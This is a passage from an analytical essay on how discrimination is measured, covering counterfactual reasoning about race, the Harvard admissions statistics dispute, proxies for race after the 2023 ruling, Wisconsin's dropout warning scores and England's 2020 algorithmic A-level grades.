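If Jamal's school is hostile to Black students, his 3.7 may be a greater achievement than the first Greg's. An employer who treats those two equally passes the name test but might still underrate Jamal. All three comparisons could rest on accurate figures, so we can't determine which one is fair by collecting better data. Hu argues that we choose between them by first deciding what racial equality requires, and she then asks what the causal reasoning adds.

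Causal reasoning can still be useful. At Berkeley it helped locate the admissions gap, which no moral principle could have done. But Hu is right that causal reasoning does not show which comparison is fair.

Weinberger uses an example about sex, taken from Kohler-Hausmann and two co-authors, that makes the same difficulty easier to see. An employer fires a man for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, which suggests sex discrimination. If he had been a woman married to a woman, he would still have lost it, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation only. Both comparisons change his sex. To choose between them, we need a view about whether sexual orientation belongs to the social category of sex and why the law protects sex. In 2020, the US Supreme Court ruled that firing someone for their sexual orientation breaks the law against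 sex discrimination in employment.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that moving from race to perceived race does not avoid the problem. An employer who reads "Jamal" perceives a social position with many associations. Anyone who insists on a name that signals race but not class has already assumed that the two can be separated. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that every test of discrimination relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers rarely state or defend either, though they do not say that such tests are impossible.

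### Paintings, capes and names

Weinberger replies that a trait can be socially constructed and still be distinct from the signals that reveal it. People pay more for an original painting than for a nearly perfect forgery because of how their society values art. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The label matters to buyers because it normally indicates whether the painting is authentic.

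He calls this "signal manipulation". In the résumé experiment, let *C* be the category (race), *S* the signal (the name) and *Y* the outcome (a callback). The researcher changes *S* from the value typical of one category to the value typical of another, and observes *Y*. The applicant remains Black throughout, but the swap still measures an effect of race because employers outside the experiment would learn of a different race through a different name.

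Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes on pedestrians would miss that people step aside for Royals, not for capes. Weinberger accepts this, but says that putting a cape on a commoner would still be a good test of whether pedestrians treat the two groups differently. It would not show what royalty is or whether the custom is wrong. He adds that a person's complaint of racial discrimination would be weaker if they would have been treated the same had they been of another race, and it is hard to see how courts could do without some version of that comparison.

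This seems a good defence of the name swap, which needs only a signal that employers recognise and an agreed view that they should not act on it. It is a weaker defence of methods that recompute an applicant's schooling and grades, because those methods have to treat race and schooling as separable over a whole life. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, would object even to the narrower use. She argues that the word "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it, so no causal finding can establish discrimination without a moral theory of what is fair. Weinberger can accept much of this, since he agrees that the choice of signal depends partly on social and moral questions.

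### Freckles and the employer's control

If Kohler-Hausmann is right that race consists partly of how people treat one another, then people cannot control their race partly because they cannot control how others treat them. Similarly, a commoner cannot become a Royal just by deciding to, because other people would still step aside for Royals and not for her. Height, by contrast, does not depend on how other people act. An employer who says that Lakisha "cannot help" her race treats as a fixed fact about her something that employers help to maintain.

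Kohler-Hausmann asks why discrimination by race is bad enough to need special constitutional protection when discrimination by freckles is not. Her answer is that racial discrimination belongs to a wider social and historical pattern. Lack of control cannot explain the difference, because freckles are as unchosen as race and about as hard to change.

Names also count against the control principle. Lakisha could apply as "L. Washington", or even as Emily, so she has some control over the signal that loses her the interview. Yet hardly anyone would think the employer had wronged her less because she could have hidden it. A defender of the principle could reply that a name is too important to ask anyone to change, but an applicant who had never liked her name would have just as good a complaint.

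Suppose an employer rejects a white applicant called Jamal Jones because he thinks Jamal is Black. Weinberger's account allows the view that this is not racial discrimination, because the name did not correctly signal Jamal's race, although he admits that people may dispute this. If the wrong lay in making someone suffer for a race they did not choose, Jamal would have an odd complaint, since the race that counted against him was not his. But if it lies in refusing to consider people the employer thinks are Black, the employer has behaved just as badly as if Jamal were Black, and Jamal has lost the same interview.

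All three cases suggest that the wrong is mainly in how people are treated, though their lack of control over the trait can make it worse. At the callback rates measured in 2001 and 2002, an applicant with a Black name had to send about 15 résumés to get one callback, while an applicant with a white name had to send about 10. Someone who cannot stop being seen as Black will face that difference again in her next job search, however much she improves her résumé.

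## The Harvard admissions trial and the dispute over proxies for race

The name-swap test is impractical for a selective American college because each invented applicant would need teachers, a school counsellor and usually an interview. Testing for discrimination therefore means studying the records of real applicants. Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes racial preferences, sued Harvard in 2014, alleging that it discriminated against Asian American applicants, and Harvard had to hand over data on six years of applications. The two sides' economists reached opposite conclusions from the same data, largely because they disagreed about whether to use one variable.

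### The personal rating

Harvard's admissions officers gave applicants separate ratings for academic work, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities, with 1 as the best. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, call the personal rating the vaguest of the four. Officers used it to rate qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness, and a 4 meant "bland or somewhat negative or immature". The figures below come from the trial judge's ruling, *Findings of Fact and Conclusion of Law* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2019). They exclude recruited athletes, and the bottom row also excludes children of alumni or staff and applicants with links to donors.

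| Share of applicants rated 1 or 2 | Asian American | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Over 60% | 46% | 17% | 9% |
| Extracurricular | Over 28% | 25% | 17% | 16% |
| Personal | 18% | 22.6% | 19.1% | 19.4% |
| Personal, among the top tenth for grades and test scores | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.2% | 47% |

Peter Arcidiacono, who testified for SFFA, thought race had influenced the personal rating. After allowing for grades, family background, recommendations and the other ratings, he estimated that an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong personal rating, and would have had a 21.6% chance without any racial preference. The groups in the bottom row are also in the same order as in Harvard's overall rating, where officers openly took race into account. Alumni interviewers, however, gave Asian American and white applicants strong personal ratings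 about equally often. Arcidiacono therefore left the officers' personal rating out of his admissions model.

David Card, Harvard's economist, included the personal rating in his model. The rating recorded qualities that the college valued and no other variable fully captured, such as leadership or the grit shown in an essay. It also drew on letters from teachers and counsellors, which were weaker on average for Asian Americans. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white applicants had very strong letters, compared with 37% of Asian Americans. Card thought that race was correlated with some of the qualities behind the personal rating, but that admissions officers did not lower anyone's rating because of race.

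Both economists used regression, which here compares applicants who are alike in everything the model includes. The federal appeals court reported the results for all applicants in its 2020 ruling, *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard*. With the personal rating in the model, an Asian American applicant's chance of admission was 0.08 percentage points lower than a similar white applicant's, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Without the rating, it was 0.34 points lower, which was statistically significant.

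Arcidiacono and colleagues estimated the penalty at about 1 percentage point for Asian American applicants who were not recruited athletes and had no link to alumni, donors or staff. Harvard admitted only about 5% of these applicants, so removing the penalty would have raised their admission rate by about 19%. Adding the personal rating to this model reduced the estimated penalty by less than half.

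The appeals judges doubted that a penalty of 0.34 points meant much, because it was an average that included many applicants whom Harvard was never likely to admit. But if race made no difference to those applicants' chances, the average penalty for the rest must have been more than 0.34 points. The judges also pointed out that the penalty was statistically significant in only one of the six years, although a small effect is harder to detect in one year's applications than in all six years' combined.

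### How the same rating can hide bias or create it

A hypothetical example shows how either economist's choice could mislead. A college has 1,000 white and 1,000 Asian American applicants, all with the same grades. Its officers rate each applicant's character as strong or ordinary, and the college admits 20% of those rated strong and 5% of the others, regardless of race.

| | White | Asian American |
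|---|---|---|
| Rated strong | 300 | 200 |
| Rated ordinary | 700 | 800 |
| Admitted | 95 | 80 |

An analyst finds a gap of 1.5 percentage points when leaving out the rating, but no gap when comparing only applicants with the same rating.

Perhaps 300 Asian American applicants deserved a strong rating, and officers marked 100 of them down because of their race. Discrimination then caused the whole 1.5-point gap, and holding the rating fixed hides it because the discrimination is in the ratings. Or perhaps only 200 Asian American applicants deserved a strong rating for their letters and essays, and officers rated everyone correctly. The college then treated everyone alike, and leaving out the rating makes it look biased. The table is the same in both cases. If officers marked down 50 applicants unfairly, the true penalty was 0.75 points, and neither analyst would find it.

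Arcidiacono and colleagues warn that accepting Harvard's argument would give employers and colleges a "blueprint" for discrimination. An employer or college could invent a rating that penalises the group it wants to exclude, then show that people with equal ratings have equal chances. There was more reason to be suspicious of the personal rating than of department, the mediator in the Berkeley case, because Harvard's own staff assigned the rating, while Berkeley applicants chose their departments.

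Harvard's lawyers argued in a brief in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* that leaving the rating out would be wrong even if race had affected it. An analyst could instead try to correct the rating, as Chiappa and Gillam do with biased references. But that requires knowing how much of the gap is bias, which the two sides disputed.

### What the trial judge found

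Judge Allison Burroughs considered both models reasonable but thought the one that included the personal rating was more complete. She found that most of the gap in personal ratings probably came from recommendations, experiences at school or real differences between applicants. She wrote that the statistics perhaps showed "what" had happened but not "why". She accepted that admissions officers might have had a slight unconscious bias, but ruled that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian Americans.

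Burroughs counted a difference as directly caused by race only if the cause lay in Harvard's admissions process. If a teacher wrote a less enthusiastic recommendation because a student was Asian American, race would still have lowered the student's chance of admission, but Burroughs regarded biases at school as beyond Harvard's control. Both the teacher's bias and an admissions officer's would violate counterfactual fairness, since the student controls neither.

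Burroughs relied heavily on testimony from admissions officers that they had not used race in the personal rating and had seen no discrimination. This testimony is good evidence against a deliberate policy but much weaker evidence against unconscious bias, because people with such a bias would not know to report it. Burroughs suggested that some officers might have "subconsciously" raised the personal ratings of Black and Hispanic applicants.

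The appeals court upheld her ruling. SFFA had implied that either racial bias explained the gap in personal ratings or the stereotypes about Asian Americans were true, and the judges called this a false dichotomy. They noted that Asian Americans also received higher academic ratings than Arcidiacono's models predicted, which he attributed to strengths missing from the data. They thought unrecorded differences could explain the personal rating too. Arcidiacono and colleagues reply that the personal rating is different because the groups with the best recorded qualifications for it did worst once the model controlled for those qualifications. The only other rating with this pattern was the overall one, in which Harvard admitted using race.

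### What the Supreme Court decided

The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina without needing to settle this dispute. It held that the preferences both universities openly gave to some minority applicants violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Court found the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, too vague for courts to measure. It also found that their programmes relied on racial stereotypes, used race as a "negative" against some applicants, and had no clear end point.

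As evidence that race was a negative, the majority cited a finding that Harvard's use of race had led it to admit 11.1% fewer Asian Americans. This figure compares admissions with and without any consideration of race, so it is separate from the penalty the economists tried to estimate. The majority reasoned that because a college has limited places, an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others.

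The trial judge found that if Harvard stopped considering race and changed nothing else, the Black share of its students would fall from about 14% to 6%. Richard Kahlenberg, an expert witness for SFFA, argued that economic preferences could nearly make up the difference. Under his proposal, Harvard would give disadvantaged applicants half the advantage it gave recruited athletes, and end its preferences for the children of donors, alumni and faculty. Roemer thought this kind of substitute for race might come close. But in one simulation that the appeals court considered, Black students' share of those admitted still fell by about 32%, while Hispanic students' share rose.

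The Supreme Court still allowed universities to consider "an applicant's discussion of how race affected his or her life", in a passage that the blog Legal Insurrection reproduces. But it also said that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", and warned universities against using essays to restore the system it had just struck down.

An essay about racist bullying can affect an admissions decision in two ways. The reader may learn that the applicant was brave or that she is Black, and may give her credit for either. The ruling permits credit for bravery but forbids credit for race. Someone who sees only the essays and the decisions will struggle to tell which one the reader credited.

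### Landscape

After the ruling, many universities turned to information about applicants' schools and neighbourhoods. The College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam, had offered a tool called Landscape since 2016. It showed a neighbourhood's median family income, typical education level, crime rate and share of single-parent families. It also showed how many of a school's pupils qualified for subsidised lunches, how many took advanced exams, and the school's average SAT score. It used no data on race. If Dana's college had used something similar, its readers would have seen that her 66 came from a school with an average of about 65, and they would have seen the same school average for a white classmate.

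Landscape seems to have had modest effects. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education cites a 2022 Brookings study which found that the tool slightly increased offers to students from disadvantaged areas but had little effect on how many enrolled, except where colleges also used it to decide on financial aid. Julie Park, a professor of education, says in the University of Maryland College of Education's *RIP Landscape* that the most comprehensive study found no increase in racial diversity, although low-income applicants were more likely to get in. She adds that if anyone was using Landscape as a proxy for race, it was not a very good one. The school funding reforms that sent money to poorer districts but not to Black students had a similar weakness.

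The College Board withdrew Landscape in September 2025, saying that federal and state policy on demographic and geographic information in admissions "continues to evolve". Edward Blum, the founder of SFFA, welcomed the decision. According to Insight Into Academia's *College Board Ends Admissions Tool Amid Federal Pressure*, he said that any tool that let colleges consider race by proxy was a legal and reputational risk.

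Kahlenberg, who had advised the College Board on Landscape, attacked its withdrawal in the Washington Monthly. He was answering the writer Naomi Schaefer Riley, who had called Landscape a way to find out a student's race without asking. She noted that 63% of Black children and 24% of white children lived with only their mother, and thought using crime rates would favour Black applicants even among families with the same income. Kahlenberg replied that admissions officers could learn an applicant's race far more easily from essays or club memberships. He also argued that a student of any race who does well in a neighbourhood with few advantages has shown determination, and that a college may fairly consider this.

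Riley's figures show a real correlation, but it is too weak to identify the race of many students. In a town with 400 white children and 100 Black children, 96 white children and 63 Black children would live with only their mother. Someone who guessed that a child from such a home was Black would be wrong about 60% of the time. Landscape gave only a neighbourhood's share of single-parent families, which is even weaker evidence of a particular child's race, though several such measures together would be stronger evidence.

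### The 2025 guidance and the case against Duke

Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance on proxies in July 2025, in a memo to federal agencies about organisations that receive federal money. Insight Into Academia's *DOJ Memo Warns Colleges* describes the guidance as non-binding but says it cast doubt on the use of geography, socioeconomic background and personal hardship. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the guidance makes a race-neutral criterion unlawful if an institution adopts it "with the intent to advantage or disadvantage individuals based on protected characteristics". Law and the Workplace's *Attorney General Pam Bondi Issues DEI Guidance to Recipients of Federal Funds* (2025) reports that Bondi also wrote that discrimination is unlawful whatever a programme's objectives.

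In 2026 the Justice Department began to accuse individual schools. It announced in May that the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles, had illegally considered race. A spokesperson told The Washington Times (2026) that the school admitted students on merit after a thorough review of each applicant. The department reached similar conclusions about the medical schools at Yale and, in late August, George Washington University, which said in *A Message Regarding the U.S. Department of Justice Inquiry* (2026) that it was disappointed. These are the department's own findings, not court judgments. The department also opened investigations into 15 more medical schools in June. FOX 13 Seattle (2026) reported that a judge had blocked the administration's attempt to collect admissions data by race.

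The U.S. Department of Justice set out its reasoning about proxies most fully in *United States' April 18, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), a letter sent to Duke University's law school on August 6. Under Duke's policy, the people reading applications did not see data on race. The department argued that essay questions and facts such as being the first in a family to attend college had served as proxies. It quoted administrators who discussed favouring applicants committed to the rule of law, "thereby possibly helping our diversity goals", and cited the admissions dean's aim of developing "effective race-neutral admissions policies". Duke told the Associated Press that it was reviewing the letter and was committed to following the law (*Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions*, 2026).

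According to the letter, the median LSAT score in 2025 was 166 for the Black applicants Duke admitted, compared with 169 for the Asian applicants and 168 for the white applicants it rejected. The department calculated that a Black applicant was about 3.5 times as likely to get in as an Asian applicant with similar academic credentials. It found that racial preferences had shrunk since the Supreme Court's ruling but had not disappeared.

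The invented table for Harvard applies here too. The department describes a model based on LSAT scores, college grades and race. If Duke gave credit for hardship or for being the first in a family to attend college, and these were more common among Black applicants, the model would show a racial gap even if no admissions reader knew or guessed anyone's race. The department says that race-neutral factors cannot explain the gap, but gives no figures from a model that includes them. It could reply that these factors are proxies, so holding them fixed would hide the discrimination. Arcidiacono makes the same argument about Harvard's personal rating. In Duke's case, it succeeds only if admissions readers were using the factors to favour applicants by race.

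### Intent, correlation or causal role

Correlation with race alone cannot make a variable an unlawful proxy, because that standard would rule out almost everything a college considers. More than 60% of Asian American applicants to Harvard had high academic ratings, compared with 9% of Black applicants. Academic performance is therefore correlated with race at least as clearly as neighbourhood crime rates are, and no one in the Harvard case proposed ignoring it.

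Bondi's guidance relies on intent instead, so it covers a kind of discrimination that a causal graph of one applicant's file would miss. A college that favours certain postcodes because mostly white people live there has let race shape its rule, even if its readers then apply the rule to everyone alike. But under this test, two colleges could adopt the same rule for different reasons and admit exactly the same students, and only one would have broken the law.

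Most colleges will also have more than one reason for such a policy. Kahlenberg defends Landscape as a way to recognise merit, admit more poor students, bring in a wider range of political views and increase racial diversity. SFFA's lawyer, Patrick Strawbridge, told the Supreme Court that a policy would be a problem only if it had no justification apart from race. As Kahlenberg describes it, Bondi's guidance is stricter and bars colleges from using socioeconomic status if their goal is racial diversity. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear two cases about schools accused of this kind of proxy discrimination, one in Virginia and one in Boston, which left the schools' policies in place but did not settle the law.

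A third approach is to ask how a college uses the variable in its decisions. If the college gives credit for growing up in a poor neighbourhood, a white applicant from that neighbourhood should get the same credit as a Black one. If only the Black applicant benefits, the college is using the address to favour a race. Landscape treated both applicants alike, although a college could have misused it.

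This approach is hard to apply to a preference for descendants of enslaved people, which Strawbridge called "a pure proxy for race". In the United States almost everyone who qualified would be Black, so there would be hardly any white applicants to compare them with. Yet slavery also caused disadvantages that persist today, and a college might want to offset those for their own sake. Cases like this require examining the college's reasons as well.

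Lack of control does not settle the argument over neighbourhoods either. Kahlenberg wants colleges to allow for parents' income and local crime rates because applicants did not choose them, much as Roemer counted parental education as a circumstance. But an applicant from a safe suburb did not choose her address, and she may lose a place because of it. Her complaint is fairly weak if the college uses addresses to help it judge applicants' ability from their grades, but much stronger if it uses them to guess applicants' race.

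The department could look for the difference at Duke by comparing white and Black applicants who were the first in their family to attend college and had similar grades, test scores and essays. If the Black applicants were much more likely to get in, first-generation status could not explain the gap. The letter does not report such a comparison.

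## Wisconsin's dropout warnings and England's 2020 exam grades

Colleges that consider an applicant's neighbourhood are usually trying to interpret grades she already has, but schools and exam regulators have also used similar facts to predict results that did not yet exist. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin predicted which pupils would fail to finish high school on time, so that schools could help them. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, predicted how students would have done in cancelled exams and awarded the predictions as grades. Both relied on facts the students had not chosen and could not change. Many people would accept using such facts to direct help but not to award grades.

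### How Wisconsin scored its pupils

The state's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) called its software the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS. Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that each pupil in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15) got a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 was supposed to mean that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time. The software used the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, along with the pupil's school and demographic details. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 40 inputs, including race, sex, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for free or cheaper school lunches.

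Each score had a margin of error, usually about 3 points. DPI labelled pupils high risk if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. With a 3-point margin, a pupil who scored 75 was labelled high risk and one who scored 77 was labelled moderate risk. About 11% of pupils got the high-risk label each year, and school counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

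Wisconsin DPI compared the warning to a car's "check engine" light, which means the driver should take a closer look. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not prescribe how schools should respond to a warning or systematically record what they did.

### Two ways to count false alarms

In April 2023, the news outlet The Markup published *False Alarm*, an investigation of DEWS by Todd Feathers. He reported that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong. According to an internal state analysis from 2021 that he obtained, the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils than for white pupils.

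Perdomo and colleagues studied about 215,000 pupils and found what looks like the opposite. DEWS overstated the risk for pupils in general, and more so for white pupils. White pupils with an 80% chance of graduating got scores of around 35, while non-white pupils with the same chance got around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached those white pupils before the non-white ones.

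Both findings can be true because false alarms can be counted in two ways. The table uses Wisconsin's actual graduation rates for 2019–20 (about 75% for Black pupils and 94% for white pupils), but the numbers of high-risk labels are invented.

| | Black pupils | White pupils |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduated on time | 750 | 940 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 50 |
| Labelled high risk but graduated on time | 330 | 40 |

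Among the pupils labelled high risk, 66% of the Black pupils and 80% of the white pupils graduated, so the label was wrong more often about white pupils. But 44% of the Black pupils who graduated had been labelled high risk, compared with 4% of the white pupils who graduated. The state's 42-point gap is probably a gap among graduates, since a gap that large among labelled pupils would be hard to reconcile with what Perdomo and colleagues found.

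Which measure matters more depends on what the label does. If it brings tutoring, the system was unfair to non-white pupils, because it ranked white pupils at the same real risk ahead of them. If it mostly makes teachers expect less of a pupil, the harm fell largely on Black pupils who were going to graduate anyway.

### Whether the label helped

To find out whether the high-risk label raised graduation rates, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just below the cut-off with pupils just above it. Two pupils whose scores plus margins come to 78.4 and 78.6 are almost the same, but only the first gets the label. If the label brings useful help, graduation rates should be higher just below the cut-off.

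Among the 1,888 pupils closest to the cut-off, the label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect could have been zero. When the researchers included pupils up to twice as far from the cut-off, the estimate fell to 2.4 points. The label seems unlikely to have greatly reduced the average graduation rate of pupils near the cut-off, but this comparison cannot measure its effect on pupils with much lower scores.

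Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and median income. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% whom each model rated most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group.

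They argue that this difference hardly matters. If tutoring raises any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 1,000 pupils from either group produces 50 more graduates. Their argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups. That is plausible for smaller classes or general tutoring, but less so for help with a particular problem, such as frequent absence, because a school-level model cannot identify the pupils who have it.

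School-level facts predict so well because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by race and income. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of pupils who leave without a diploma. The state could send those schools more teachers without labelling individual children. But a school-level model misses struggling pupils at successful schools. The full model gave about 10% of the pupils in the test less than a 90% chance of graduating even though they were not in the school-level model's high-risk group.

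DPI stopped providing the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to school districts, Wisconsin DPI (2023) called this a pause while it explored tools that would better serve staff and students. Its dashboard page still lists the scores as unavailable. The state's on-time graduation rate reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to Wisconsin DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. Graduation rates could therefore rise without the warnings, though this does not prove that the warnings were useless.

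### Whether to give the model a pupil's race

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021), Renzhe Yu, Hansol Lee and René Kizilcec used the records of 93,457 students at a large American university to predict who would drop out after a year. They built models with and without four facts about each student: sex, membership of an underrepresented minority, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need. Including these facts made no difference to overall accuracy and improved the models' fairness only slightly.

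They favoured including them anyway, because a model given a student's race can account for structural inequalities. They wrote that leaving race out could be "construed as subscribing to a 'colorblind' ideology", which critics consider racist because it helps preserve the status quo.

In *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues answer that this charge can apply whether a model includes race or leaves it out. Suppose a school suspends Black pupils for behaviour that earns white pupils a warning. A teacher who sees only that a pupil is at risk because of his suspensions may blame him and overlook the school's part. But a teacher who sees that he is at risk because he is Black may decide that his family does not value education. Their argument seems right, and it means the effect of including race depends partly on what the teacher already believes.

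Their other main objection is that a prediction based on unchangeable facts gives a teacher nothing to act on. Suppose homelessness makes pupils miss school, and also makes them more likely to drop out for other reasons. A model that includes homelessness may give less weight to absences, because the two often occur together. The teacher then learns that a pupil is at risk because she is homeless. The school usually cannot change that, but it might have been able to help her get to class.

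A model that relies on race may also be slow to reflect students' progress. If a school runs a successful programme for Black boys, their attendance and grades improve, but the model still rates them lower because of their race. Baker and colleagues call this "demographic destiny".

DEWS partly avoided the first problem. Besides the overall score, it gave separate risk ratings for attendance, discipline, changes of school and test results, so a counsellor could see that a pupil had missed more than 20 days. But a pupil could be at high risk overall without a high rating in any of these, and the counsellor would then have had much less information to act on.

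Baker and colleagues recommend using demographic data mainly to check models. A state could build its model without race, then compare the model's errors for Black and white pupils. Wisconsin's analysis and the study by Perdomo and colleagues both depended on records of race, so a state that stopped collecting them could not find this kind of problem. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, also defend leaving group membership out of predictions. They disagree with the common view in machine learning that doing so achieves little and may make predictions worse for everyone.

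### Grades from a school's past results

England's education secretary cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), students were to get the grade they would most likely have achieved if the exams had gone ahead. The most disputed grades were for A levels, the subject exams that many English students take at 18 and universities use to choose among applicants. Teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual expected the predicted grades to be too generous, so in larger classes its model used the teachers' rankings but not their predicted grades.

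The model first calculated what share of each grade a school should get in each subject. For a grade *k*,

share of grade k = c_k + r(q_k − p_k).

Here c_k is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject in recent years, q_k is the share predicted for the 2020 class from national data and the class's results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and p_k is the same prediction for the school's earlier classes. The proportion of students whose GCSE results Ofqual could find is r. The model started from the school's past results and adjusted them if the new class had done better or worse in its GCSEs than earlier classes. It then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, and a final step kept national results close to those of previous years.

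Suppose Amira is in a maths class of 20 at a school where nobody has got an A* (the top grade) in maths for three years. Her teacher predicts an A* and ranks her first. Ofqual has everyone's GCSE results, so r is 1.

| Grade | School's past results | Predicted for past classes | Predicted for 2020 class | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| A | 10% | 12% | 15% | 13% |
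| B | 25% | 25% | 26% | 26% |
| C | 30% | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| D or lower | 35% | 32% | 28% | 31% |

The class did better at GCSE than earlier classes, which raises its share of A* grades from zero to 2%. In a class of 20, that is less than half a student, so Amira gets an A unless the final national adjustment helps her. Even if she had the best GCSE results in the country, they would count only as part of the class's results. She is already first in the ranking, so better work in the sixth form could not have moved her up.

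She would have got her A* in a class of four, because Ofqual let teachers' grades stand in classes of about five or fewer, where there were too few past results to be a good guide. For larger classes of up to about 15, it combined the teachers' grades with the model's. Small classes are more common at independent (fee-paying) schools, which probably helps explain why those schools gained most when the results came out on 13 August. Their share of A* and A grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensives.

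39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted, mostly by one grade. Emails released under freedom of information law (John Dickens, Schools Week, 2021) include a warning from before results day that the method would judge students on their school's record rather than their own merit, and would penalise improving schools.

Students protested, many of whom had lost university places, and on 17 August Ofqual stopped using the calculated grades as the sole basis for results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students got either the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. About 38% of A-level grades in England were A* or A, up from 25% in 2019, so Ofqual was right that teachers would be generous. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that grades rose most at schools with lower past results, probably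 because those schools had more room to improve.

### The new arrow from school to grade

In ordinary years, schools affect grades through what their students learn, much as Dana's school affected her test score. In 2020, Ofqual added a direct arrow from school to grade in the causal graph. Two students who knew the same amount of maths could get different grades because one school had a better record than the other. In an ordinary year, Amira could have got her A* by writing an excellent exam.

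Ofqual could reply that it was trying to predict exam results, and that a school's record is good evidence of what its students would have got. School-level predictions work in Wisconsin for the same reason, and the reasoning may be sound on average. But universities use an A-level grade to judge what one student can do, and Amira's A was mainly evidence about the students who had taken maths at her school before her.

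### Whether purpose decides the matter

The two cases suggest a rule that facts pupils cannot control may be used to direct help but not to lower a grade. Using them to direct help seems right because pupils often need help for reasons they did not choose. Suppose discrimination has reduced a Black pupil's chance of graduating from 85% to 70%. A counterfactually fair score would be 85, her score without the effects of her race, so she would get no warning. A system that ignored everything pupils could not control would overlook many of those who most needed help.

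The rule also explains why using a school's record seems acceptable in the Wisconsin case but not in the English one. Perdomo and colleagues would use the record to decide where to send more teachers, while Ofqual used it to decide who got an A*.

One objection is that a warning can do harm even if the state means it as help. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a student who had attended Milwaukee schools says that a "high risk" label can make children feel "less than" others. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout predictions, however accurate, stigmatise students. This resembles Anderson's complaint that luck egalitarians would insult the people they help. A label could also make a pupil more likely to drop out, if teachers expect less of him and he stops trying.

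The Wisconsin data do not rule this out. For non-white pupils, the label's estimated effect on graduation was about 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −7 to 11, so the label could have substantially raised or lowered their graduation rate. Graduation rates also would not show whether pupils who graduated had felt humiliated.

The label's uncertain benefit also matters legally. García Mathewson (2023) explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that American governments may treat people differently by race only to serve a compelling interest, and only by narrowly tailored means. Preventing dropout sounds like a compelling interest, but using race for that purpose is hard to defend if the warnings do not prevent it. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told her that stigma without a demonstrable benefit could violate pupils' civil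 rights. He recommended using data on whole schools where that would serve the purpose.

A second objection is that help is limited, so giving it to some pupils leaves less for others. Baker and colleagues imagine a rich white boy who is failing his classes and often absent, but whom a model rates as low risk because of his background. He may lose a place in a tutoring group because of facts he did not choose, much as Amira lost her A*. They also imagine a model that predicts which pupils will be involved in violence. Innocent pupils in high-risk groups suffer if the school responds with extra surveillance, while pupils in low-risk groups miss out if it responds with after-school clubs.

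Purpose matters, but so do how much a mistake would harm the student and whether anyone can correct it. A teacher who notices that the boy is failing can still help him, whatever his score. Amira's teacher had already said that she deserved an A*, but Ofqual replaced his grade with a lower one from its model. A warning that only a counsellor sees is less likely to do harm than one that follows a pupil from class to class.

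Ofqual's final policy came close to the second half of the rule, since a school's record could no longer pull a grade below the teacher's prediction, but it could still raise a grade above it. The model had put about 2% of grades above what the teachers predicted, and those students kept the higher grade. A student whose school had a strong record could therefore win a university place over an equally able student from another school. If the objection is that nobody should lose out because of their school's past, it also applies to the student who missed out on the place.

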